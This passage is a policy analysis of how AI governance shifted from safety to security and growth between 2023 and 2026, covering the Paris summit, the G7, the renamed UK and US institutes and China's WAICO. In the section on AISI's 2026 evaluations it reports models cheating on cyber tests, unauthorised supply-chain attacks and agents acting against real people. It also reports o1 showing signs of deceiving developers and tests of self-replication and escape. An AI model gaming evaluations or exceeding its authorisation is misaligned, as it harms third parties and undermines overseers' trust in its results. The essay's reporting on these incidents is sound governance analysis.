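| catastrophic | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| sustainable | 3 | 6 | 1 |

The Bletchley text published by the UK government has about 1,140 words and the Paris text about 800, so the raw counts slightly exaggerate the difference. Per thousand words, "safe" and "safety" together fall from about 13 uses to between seven and eight, and "risk" falls from about 16 to about one. The Paris text still uses "safe", mostly in phrases such as "ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", but largely omits the dangers AI should be safe from.

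Counts like these are crude, and how the word "safety" is used matters more than the totals. Two of the four uses in Paris refer to the earlier summits, while at Bletchley the word often came with a task, such as testing or research. This difference supports the same conclusion as the counts.

### Who signed

The copy of the summit statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission, while Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) gives 61 countries. The French list of 11 February names Estonia twice and omits Cambodia. It also includes the software company Hugging Face, the university Sciences Po and several campaigning and research bodies. Officials in Brussels filed the statement as a non-binding instrument, according to the Council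 of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025).

Of the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration, 22 also signed the Paris statement. The six that did not were Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. Seven African countries signed in Paris, up from three at Bletchley.

China signed the summit statement, having joined neither of the government declarations in Seoul. The text was easy for Beijing to accept because it calls for capacity-building and open models, endorses a global dialogue and a scientific panel under the United Nations, and imposes no testing. It also lists the 2025 World AI Conference, which China convenes, among the next "milestones". Chinese vice-premier Zhang Guoqing told the summit that China wanted to promote development, safeguard security and share AI achievements.

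Britain's official reason for refusing to sign, given in a brief statement, was that the summit's text did not go far enough in defining global governance or in addressing AI's effect on national security. The complaint about security is accurate, since the word "security" does not appear in the body of the text. It also fitted the direction of British policy, as the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute soon after the summit.

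The American reason for not signing is harder to establish. Vance's speech is the closest thing to an official explanation, but he gave no reason in it. Press coverage added little. Deseret News (2025), citing Reuters, reported that he had refused to sign but not what he objected to. An Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times, *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025), presented the speech as a rebuke to Europe and described a "three-way rift" over AI.

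Vance's speech conflicted with the summit statement. He ridiculed the policing of "so-called misinformation", while the signatories promised to protect information integrity. He wanted international rules that foster AI rather than strangle it, and the signatories wanted more coordination of governance through the United Nations. These differences are a plausible motive for the American refusal to sign, but no American official cited them. The speeches did not cause the disagreement over the wording. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) shows that EU delegations had the text by 7 February, four days before Vance spoke.

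Britain and the United States both refused to sign the statement. Britain complained that it did too little on governance and security, while Vance's speech suggests that Washington thought it did too much on governance.

### The G7 and "AI for Prosperity"

Four months later, both governments endorsed a text that moved further towards opportunity. On 17 June 2025, at their summit in Alberta, Canada, the G7 (2025) leaders issued a *Statement on AI for Prosperity*. They promised to speed up the use of AI in public services, help small firms adopt it, meet AI's demand for energy and widen access in developing countries. Canada, as chair, launched a "GovAI Grand Challenge" to find ways to overcome obstacles to using AI in government.

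Kraus (2025) observed in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, published on Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, that "safety" appears "exactly zero times" in this text. The word is also absent from the annex. "Safe" occurs once, in the name of a 2024 plan. "Risk" also occurs once, where the leaders acknowledge developing countries' worries about "disruption and exclusion from today's technological revolution", so the only danger they call a risk is partly that of being left without AI.

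The leaders do address harm, referring four times to "negative externalities", the economists' term for costs that fall on other people, by which they mainly mean the strain on energy grids. They mention national security twice. They also refer to the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 used in 2023 to ask developers to test for weapons knowledge and self-copying models. In 2025 the leaders instead present it, under the heading "Unlock AI opportunity through trust-building", as a way to make customers of small firms more confident.

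In line with the statement, the G7 (2025) ministers for industry and digital affairs reported later that year that they had held "rapid solution labs" and were building a shared catalogue of AI tools for governments.

### Did liberal democracies abandon AI safety?

Kraus argues that the Paris summit and the G7 statement belong to a wider retreat, and he gives other examples. In 2024, AI companies signed an accord at the Munich Security Conference to protect elections from deceptive AI content. It expired at the end of that year, and nobody replaced it. In 2025, NATO adopted a plan to bring new technologies into use within 24 months and accepted some procedural risk to do so. The European Commission withdrew a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in applying the AI Act, and the American Congress considered banning most state laws on AI.

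The Munich accord covered only one year of elections, so its expiry is weak evidence. The NATO passage is also weak evidence, because it is about how armies buy equipment. The liability proposal is stronger evidence, because it would have given injured people a legal remedy.

Kraus attributes much of the shift to the Trump administration, but not all of it. France changed its position before Trump's second term. In 2022 it had proposed extending the AI Act to general-purpose models, but in late 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. By then it had a company to protect, Mistral AI, which had raised €105 million. One of Mistral's co-founders, the former minister Cédric O, warned that the Act "could kill Mistral". The dates of the Paris working group fit this account, since it met for seven months before February 2025 and so must have started well before the American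 election in November 2024.

The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed the change and praised the vice-president for rejecting Europe's "risk-averse" approach to regulation. Kraus grants that delay has advantages, since governments that regulate later can write rules for the technology as it then exists, but he fears that they will lack institutions and mutual trust when they need them.

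His history of the G7 also allows a comparison of 2025 with the years before ChatGPT. The leaders' documents of 2016 to 2018 were mostly enthusiastic about AI, and the heavy emphasis on danger came only after ChatGPT. But in 2018 the G7 leaders also undertook to encourage industry to deal with safety, bias and misuse. The 2025 statement has less on these subjects than the 2018 one, so 2025 does not look like a simple return to normal after an exceptional 2023.

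A defender of the governments could reply that safety work continued after leaders dropped it from their speeches, in technical bodies that do not need a summit's attention. Kraus himself supplies much of the evidence, though he calls such examples "increasingly the exception". Several national institutes were testing models together, and the British and Canadian ones had signed a memorandum. International standards bodies were writing guidance on "red teaming", which means attacking a system to find its faults. Researchers had produced the Singapore Consensus on priorities for safety research, and Britain was still backing the *International AI Safety Report*. Britain and China had held their first dialogue on AI.

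The reply shows that "abandoned" is too strong a word, but not that the technical work was protected from the change of framing. The British institute announced that it would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. The American one, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, took on the task of guarding American technology against "burdensome" foreign regulation. When technical bodies find a dangerous capability, ministers decide how to respond.

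Von der Leyen offered a different defence, arguing that growth and safety support each other. Even Vance left room for this argument, saying near the end of his speech that concerns about safety do not all "go out the window". The claim is reasonable, because an accident that frightened the public could damage the industry for years. Kraus makes the same point about disasters on the scale of Chernobyl. But the defence needs measures for both growth and safety, and the G7 text has them only for growth. The leaders told their ministers to deliver a work plan on AI and energy before the end of 2025, but gave them no task or deadline for testing the models that would use the energy.

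## How the United Kingdom moved from safety to security and growth

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 inherited Sunak's AI Safety Institute and at first seemed likely to go further than he had. In that month's King's Speech, which sets out a government's programme, ministers said they would look for suitable legislation to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. By February 2025 they had not introduced a bill. That month Britain refused to sign the Paris statement and, three days later, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute.

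### The Opportunities Action Plan

By then the government had set its priorities. On 13 January 2025 it published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, 50 recommendations by Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped Sunak prepare the Bletchley summit. Keir Starmer, the prime minister, accepted all of them. They included a twentyfold increase in public computing power by 2030 and "growth zones", where data-centre builders would get faster planning decisions and better access to electricity. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* reports that ministers also wanted to open public data to developers training models and to spread AI through public services.

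Clifford could move from a summit on catastrophic risk to a plan for growth without much contradiction, because Sunak had also argued that leadership on safety would bring investment. Labour kept that link but started with growth. In a written statement recorded in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), ministers described the prosperity they expected from the plan and then said that none of it was possible unless they reduced AI's risks. Risk had been the subject of British AI diplomacy in 2023, but in 2025 ministers presented reducing it as a condition for prosperity.

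### Peter Kyle's reasons

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the new name, AI Security Institute (AISI), on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of defence and foreign ministers. He said the name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, the interior ministry. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

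On the same day, Kyle announced an agreement with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to explore how AI could improve public services and scientific research. A different government team, the Sovereign AI unit, had negotiated it, but the government now wanted Anthropic as a partner in growth while its own institute tested the company's models for dangerous capabilities.

Ten days later Kyle (2025) gave fuller reasons in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee. He wrote that the name matched what the public expected of such a body, that other teams in his department were dealing with bias, and that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly risen over the previous 18 months. He told the institute to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He did not name the Chinese company DeepSeek,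 which had released its open model a few weeks earlier. He also warned that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, so he now treated loss of control, the most contested risk on the Bletchley agenda, as a security issue.

Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. But eWeek, a trade publication, called the renaming a significant departure from the original goal of exploring "all the risks", including social harms. The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), from the AI Now Institute, a New York research group, described the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning towards frontier AI in defence and national security.

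### Did the work change?

The institute's founders had described its purpose broadly. *AI Safety Institute*, an overview from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), gives its mission as minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. In DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". The Soviet satellite had alarmed one side in a rivalry, but ministers were describing a surprise to everyone. Kyle's talk of protecting British citizens "and those of our allies" was narrower.

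The institute's publications allow a rough test of whether its research narrowed too. AISI's blog lists 25 posts from before the renaming and 41 from 2026, up to 26 October. The table compares some of these posts, along with a few from 2025.

| Subject | Before the renaming | Since the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Part of the first published evaluations, May 2024 | Evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3; estimates of how fast the capability is growing |
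| Chemistry and biology | Part of the same evaluations | Largely unpublished; two posts on biological AI in October 2026 |
| Loss of control | "Safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe, from August 2024 | Tests of self-replication, escape from sealed test environments and sabotage of safety research |
| Influence on people | Study of whether AI should seem human, September 2024 | Studies of voters, persuasion and flattery by chatbots |
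| Crime | No post | Fraud, cybercrime and child sexual abuse images |
| Society and work | Research grants, October 2024 | A pilot study of productivity; a survey of how people use AI agents |
| Bias and freedom of speech | No post | Excluded by ministers |

The press noticed the change in the bottom row, but the institute had published almost nothing on the subject that ministers removed. It had planned to study society more widely, and AISI reported in February 2024 that the Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield was joining to lead work on "societal impacts". That work continued. AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, three months after the institute became a security body, named six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. It described societal resilience, which includes overreliance on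 AI and threats to jobs, as new for 2025.

The emphasis moved towards cyberattacks. Ten of the 41 titles from 2026 contain the word "cyber", and none of the 25 earlier ones do. The new name may have encouraged this, but the models had also become much better at hacking, and the institute would probably have responded to that under its old name, the AI Safety Institute, too. This seems likely because research on loss of control, which a narrow idea of security would have pushed aside, also grew. In February 2026 the institute announced that it and its partners had raised £27 million for research on aligning AI with human intent, and that 60 projects would share the first grants.

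### The evaluations of 2026

The institute's cyber evaluations use two main kinds of test. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In a cyber range, it must carry out a whole attack on a simulated network, with each step depending on the one before. Cyber range tests are closer to what a criminal or a hostile state would do.

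In spring 2026 the institute assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which continued earlier progress on the challenges and improved significantly on the simulated attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to complete one of those attacks from start to finish. In May the institute reported that the length of cyber tasks leading models can finish alone was doubling every few months, and that the pace had increased. These results fit Kyle's security language well.

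Other findings fit the security label badly. In July the institute reported that models had cheated in every one of its cyber capability evaluations. In September it found that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install, more often than the company's earlier models did. By the usual definitions these are safety failures, because no terrorist or foreign spy gave the instructions.

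The institute then had an accident of its own during a routine cyber evaluation, when AI agents under test took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute published an incident report, described new protections for its test systems on 1 October, and three weeks later examined why the model involved, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack. A security test had produced a loss-of-control incident inside a government body, so the distinction between safety and security now had little practical use.

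Kyle's promise that the institute's work would not change was therefore mostly accurate for its public research. AI Now's worry about defence is harder to judge, because the institute says it cannot publish everything it does. Its public agenda lists dual-use science, meaning scientific skills that can serve both medicine and weapons, but gives no details of that work. Kyle told Onwurah that the defence laboratory helps with this work, so any change from the closer tie to the military would be in work that outsiders cannot check.

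### What Washington did with its institute

Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025. His explanation was far more combative than Kyle's. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that officials had used "censorship and regulations" for too long "under the guise of national security". He gave the centre mainly national security work. It would test for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and look for hidden backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems.

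Both this list and Kyle's include weapons and hacking. The American list adds rivalry between states and does not mention systems escaping human control, unless "demonstrable risks" covers them. The centre was to assess "the state of international AI competition" and help secure American dominance of international standards. Testing remained voluntary for companies, as in Britain. Chris MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the change as the same core mission under a new name. That is a fair description of the testing, but it omits the centre's new job of defending American companies against foreign rules.

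In the autumn of 2026, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its third name, because President Trump had ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), the order's stated reason was that the new term better captured the technology's promise and "rapidly advancing capabilities". In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing a report in The Information, described a plan for three senior CAISSI officials to report to presidential advisers. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

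Money and staff have probably mattered more to the American centre than names. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The government dismissed one director within days of hiring him in April 2026, and his successor resigned after a few months. By August members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports. Some critics fear that officials close to the president could soften its findings to suit industry, while others think the move might bring it more prominence and funding.

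### The technology agreement of September 2025

Britain and the United States made growth the formal basis of their cooperation on AI in the Technology Prosperity Deal, which Starmer and Trump signed on 18 September 2025 during Trump's state visit. The deal is a memorandum, not a treaty, and covers AI, quantum computing and civil nuclear power. American companies announced about £31 billion of investment alongside it, including £22 billion from Microsoft.

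In the deal, the two governments also undertook to continue the partnership between the British institute and the American centre. Their predecessors had signed a separate agreement in April 2024 that dealt only with testing, and the two institutes had jointly examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The new deal made cooperation on testing one item in an agreement about investment. This gives the testers powerful sponsors but also ties them to disputes unrelated to AI models. In December 2025 newspapers reported that Washington had suspended the deal over trade disagreements, including Britain's digital services tax and food standards.

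The institutes kept working together regardless. They had examined American products together in 2024, but in July 2026 they published a joint assessment of a Chinese competitor's open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. They found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability.

### A network without the word "safety"

The international network of institutes, which Gina Raimondo had proposed at Seoul, first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) aimed to bring about "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety" through research, joint testing, common guidance and help for countries at every level of development.

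In December 2025, at a meeting in San Diego, the same ten members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the network's "evolving priorities" and the need for the science of evaluation to keep up with the technology. Ministers linked that science to public trust, and trust to adoption, new jobs and business opportunities, but did not specifically explain why the new name dropped "safety".

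The American position is the most likely reason the network dropped "safety" from its name, since the United States had removed the word from the name of its own centre six months earlier, but no official said so. Governments with different fears about AI can also work together on measurement. Canada, Singapore and Australia still have bodies called AI safety institutes, and they could accept the network's new name without changing their own. The drawback is that the new name describes a method without saying what it is for.

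Its work has also become more technical. At a July 2026 meeting in Seoul, members completed their first guidance document, for outside evaluators. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it explains how to choose tests, make results comparable and draw out a model's full ability. Alongside the document, the Canadian institute discussed how much evaluators can reveal without helping someone build a weapon, so the old subject had not disappeared.

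British officials still choose between "safety" and "security" according to the audience. In May 2026 the institute described a new agreement as a partnership with the "Australian AI Safety Institute" on evaluation and sharing research. Ministers announced the same agreement in DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks*. A month later the institute published a joint statement with Germany on "safety and security".

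### Talking to China

China has never belonged to the network, although it signed the Bletchley Declaration. When David Lammy, then foreign secretary, flew to Beijing in October 2024, Scott Singer argued in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) that AI safety was one of the few subjects on which the two governments could cooperate. He reasoned that neither wants AI to help a terrorist with a biological weapon, or a powerful system to deceive its developers, whichever country built the system. In OpenAI's own tests, its o1 model had just shown early signs of both problems.

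Singer also offered evidence that Beijing took these risks seriously. Premier Li Qiang and the foreign minister, Wang Yi, had called for measures to keep AI under human control, and the Communist Party's main policy document of 2024 had linked AI safety to national security. Singer thought that this made agreement easier and that security language had brought China closer to the Western discussion of catastrophic risk.

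He proposed work that would be unlikely to strengthen China's military: emergency contacts between safety authorities, common conditions for deploying dangerous models, and research on how to verify developers' claims. Britain and China had held their first dialogue on AI by the summer of 2025. Their contacts have been limited to talks between officials, with nothing like the joint testing that Britain does with the United States.

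Security objections to cooperating with China on AI predate the renaming of the AI Safety Institute. Before the Bletchley summit, the former prime minister Liz Truss asked Rishi Sunak to withdraw China's invitation, arguing that Beijing sees AI as a means of state control and a tool of national security. MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, was warning at the time that Chinese spies had approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online, partly to obtain industrial and technological secrets. Anyone who takes that warning seriously will also see a meeting between AI researchers as a chance for China to collect information.

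Singer accepted part of this. He advised Britain to check whether each technical exchange could improve China's AI, and not to cooperate on the content rules through which Beijing requires AI to reflect "core socialist values". The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether officials can separate safety knowledge from capability knowledge reliably enough. They probably can for emergency contacts, but it is much harder for testing, because an evaluator who explains how to draw out a model's full hacking ability has also explained how to make it better at hacking.

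The institute's research in July 2026 found that two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The narrower gap matters to both sides of the argument because, as Chinese models get closer to the frontier, Britain's own safety depends more on how Chinese developers handle them, and a careless exchange could give away more.

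## China's offer of AI development to poorer countries

While Britain, the United States and their partners built institutes to test frontier AI models, China directed its AI diplomacy at countries without such models. Its diplomats mainly argued that every country should be able to develop and use AI, and that stronger countries should help weaker ones do so. China gave this policy an institution in July 2026, when 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

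### The texts of 2023 and 2025

President Xi Jinping presented the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at a Beijing forum on the Belt and Road, China's programme of building and financing infrastructure abroad. Its central principle is that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, have equal rights to develop and use AI. Wu Zhaohui made the same claim at Bletchley Park two weeks later. The Initiative also calls for developing countries to have more say in AI governance and to receive help in closing the AI gap, and it opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development.

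The Initiative also calls for safety tests graded by level of risk and says AI must always remain under human control. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a World Internet Conference paper by a group of mostly Chinese experts, sums up the Initiative and later Chinese documents as guidelines to address "the risks of technological loss of control". Like the Bletchley Declaration, the Initiative provides no money and sets no deadline for these safety measures.

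China's government published its Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference, an annual trade fair and political meeting in Shanghai. The plan's opening lines call AI "an international public good" (Xinhua, *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Economists use "public good" for something that many people can use without using it up, such as a lighthouse. If AI is a public good in this sense, a government that withholds it from others has to justify doing so.

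The plan's 13 points include data centres and clean electricity, open-source software, shared technical standards and capacity-building for the Global South. One point is on safety and contains proposals for risk assessment, different rules for different levels of risk, exchange of information about threats and an emergency response system. This is more detailed than the Initiative, and much of it would fit a British or American document. The plan is an appeal to all countries but binds none of them, including China.

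China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the new organisation on the same day. According to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*, he warned an audience that included many delegates from developing countries that AI could become a "monopoly". He offered them training, joint research and open-source models, and spoke of "safe and equitable" use of AI. Xi took the proposal to that year's summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum, where the United States skipped the leaders' session. By June 2026 the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) was describing the organisation as a response to "the call of the Global South to bridge the digital and intelligent divide".

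### Development, security and the chip controls

Chinese officials usually pair the words "development" and "security", including in joint texts with other states. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* translates a joint text in which the leaders of that Eurasian group promise to "consistently uphold a balance between development and security". The World Internet Conference experts write in English of "balanced development and safety". Both are standard translations of the same Chinese phrase, in which the word *anquan* can mean either "security" or "safety", so an English reader may take the first text as a promise about state power and the second as a promise about accidents.

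British ministers also linked safety to development in 2025, when they presented lower risk as a condition of prosperity. China also treats development as a right of states, which lets it condemn American export controls without denying that AI is dangerous. If every state has an equal right to develop AI, a government that withholds chips needs a security reason strong enough to override that right, and Chinese leaders say Washington does not have one.

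Xi made this argument when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the day after the signing. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* reports that he called for a "just and equitable" system of governance and warned against "overstretching the national security concept". China's ambassador in London had used almost the same words about Britain in 2025. *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*, in the Italian newspaper La Verità, adds that Xi criticised restrictions on advanced chip exports. He said AI should be a "symphony" of international cooperation, not one country's solo effort.

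The World Internet Conference experts also attack the export controls on safety grounds. They argue that countries cut off from technology become less able and less willing to take part in safety work, which weakens the common response to cross-border risks. They also say that the controls have failed to stop AI from spreading and may damage the country that imposes them. The claim that the controls have failed is hard to reconcile with the complaint about a denied right, since ineffective controls cannot deny very much. The experts could answer that controls raise the price of AI without stopping its spread, and that higher prices hurt poorer buyers most.

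It is doubtful how far poorer countries share China's grievance. American chip controls have mainly targeted China itself, and most low-income countries lack advanced chips because they cannot afford them or the electricity to run them. The complaint had a wider basis for a few months in 2025, after the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped chip sales to much of the world. The Trump administration withdrew the rule before it took effect. Governments under American sanctions have a more direct interest. At WAICO's first meeting, in Beijing, an Iranian foreign ministry official called for affordable access to computing power and models for all countries and condemned "unilateral coercive measures", according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

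France, India and China all present AI as an economic opportunity, but they explain the lack of access to it differently. Macron blamed Europe's slowness for its lack of AI, and Modi spoke of unequal access without accusing anyone. Chinese leaders blame monopoly and restriction. Although their appeal is about development, it implies an unnamed adversary, as a security framing does.

### What Beijing has put on the table

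China's most useful contribution so far has probably come from companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which publish open-weight models that anyone with suitable computers can run and adapt without paying the developer for each use. At a United Nations meeting on AI in July 2026, Chinese officials presented these cheap models as a public good that could narrow global inequality, while American officials argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

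Sam Daws, an adviser to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, made the case for open models in an interview with Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper. A university or ministry can take a Chinese model and adapt it to local languages and needs, for example in South-East Asian schools or on farms in sub-Saharan Africa. He suggested that Chinese developers work with Masakhane, a network of researchers on African languages. A closed model on an American company's servers gives users much less freedom to adapt it, since the company decides who may use it and what they may change.

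Countries still need computing power to run open-weight models. A United Nations scientific panel estimated in 2026 that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. China is thus short of the resource that many of its partners lack most. Beijing also cannot be sure that Chinese companies will keep releasing models, because the companies decide what to publish. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a dialogue organised by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, at which participants noted that Chinese firms were becoming less open under commercial pressure and releasing some models in stages.

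The state's own pledges are smaller and easier to count. Anna Sytnik, a Russian policy analyst, lists them in the newspaper Kommersant (*Интеллектуальное большинство*). China has promised developing countries 5,000 places on training courses. Shared evenly among a hundred countries, that would be 50 places each, too few to staff an industry. China has also promised to set up centres for applying AI with regional groups of states and to give 30 countries MAZU, a weather-warning system. Sytnik's list includes no pledges of computing power.

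China's plans mention infrastructure more than its pledges do. At the Shanghai conference, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning ministry, released an action plan on cooperation in eight areas, including computing, open ecosystems and security governance. It also published examples of AI in use in more than 20 countries. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) mentions a separate plan on the ethics of AI. China has pursued the same programme at the United Nations, where it sponsored a General Assembly resolution on capacity-building in 2024.

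### The agreement and its members

Governments signed a treaty in Shanghai, after endorsing declarations at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and should steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the ceremony, although WAICO is not a UN agency. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software.

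Sytnik analysed the agreement's text, which Russia's foreign ministry published. Any state may join the organisation. Each member has one vote on the council, which seeks consensus but can decide by a two-thirds majority if it doesn't reach one. The organisation deals only with civil uses of AI, as the Paris signatories did. Members fund it through annual contributions, and the council may accept gifts from states, companies and individuals.

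Laos formally has the same vote as China, but Sytnik looks for the inequality in the stages before a vote. The secretariat, which prepares the council's work, sits in Shanghai, and members have no guaranteed turn at the chair, although they must consider regional balance. The agreement does not cap one donor's share of the budget or require a public register of gifts. It creates no permanent panel of independent scientists, though the organisation intends to work on technical standards. Members who disagree about the treaty consult each other, with no compulsory arbitration.

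TNW, citing Reuters, counted ten African and twelve Asian founders, plus Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. With China, the total is 29. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records eight more signatures two weeks later.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | 13 countries, among them China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Pakistan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
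| Africa | 10 countries | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela | Dominica |

South Africa and Ethiopia also belong to the organisation. By 12 August, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, was citing 38 founding states. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, later told his country's senate that about 50 had joined, according to *باكستان تنضم إلى منظمة عالمية في الذكاء الاصطناعي تقودها الصين*, a report by Syria's state news agency, SANA. Dar may have included governments that had only said they intended to join. He expected the first council meeting in mid-December.

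Signing a treaty also differs from ratifying it, which means accepting it as law. China ratified the agreement first, and Sytnik writes that many signatories have not yet finished ratifying it. Russia's government has accepted it by decree. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) gives 26 November 2026 as the date both the decree and the agreement take effect, though that may be the date for only one of them.

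Beyond this, members have committed to little more than paying contributions, sitting on the council and trying to settle disputes by talking. Nothing in the terms Sytnik describes obliges them to test models, share computing power or restrict a use of AI. Despite the commitment to civil uses, the Iranian delegation at the Beijing meeting condemned American and Israeli use of AI in war. It also proposed a department for AI ethics.

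Several countries that China might have expected to join WAICO have not. Sytnik counts seven of the 11 members of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, among the signatories. India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have not signed. India wants to represent the Global South itself. When BRICS leaders met in Delhi in September 2026, they welcomed the World AI Conference in their declaration but did not mention WAICO. Bangladesh chose to be an observer, and Singapore was still considering its invitation.

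Kazakhstan joined both the American and the Chinese initiatives. On 25 June 2026, its minister for AI, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the declaration of accession to Pax Silica, the American-led partnership on AI supply chains (Government of Kazakhstan, *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure*, 2026). Three weeks later he represented Kazakhstan at the signing of the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. The agreement allows this, and joining both is a reasonable policy for a country that wants American investment and Chinese technology.

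China has also invited governments that are unlikely to join WAICO. Zerkalo.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*, citing a Brussels news service, reports that Beijing asked the European Commission to join. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit* reports that Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, publicly called on the United States to do so before the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Beijing gives up nothing by inviting them, and the invitations support its claim that WAICO is open to all, while the Western groups choose their members.

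### A route to AI, or a display

Supporters of WAICO point to the limits of existing institutions. Sytnik notes that the United Nations can bring 193 states together to agree on principles, but does not distribute chips, cloud computing or rights to models. An organisation that trained specialists and matched countries' needs with suppliers would fill a gap. Daws thinks WAICO could contribute to capacity-building and common standards if it works with UN agencies and lets each government set its own priorities. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries who are being left behind", and that it was making inroads in South-East Asia.

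Several participants in the Brookings dialogue, held on 23 July 2026, a week after the signing, were unimpressed by WAICO. The dialogue's rules kept speakers anonymous, but Tanner and colleagues report that they complained that few senior figures had signed the agreement and that those who had came mainly from large emerging economies. They also said that no Western states and hardly any African ones took part, and called WAICO more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments.

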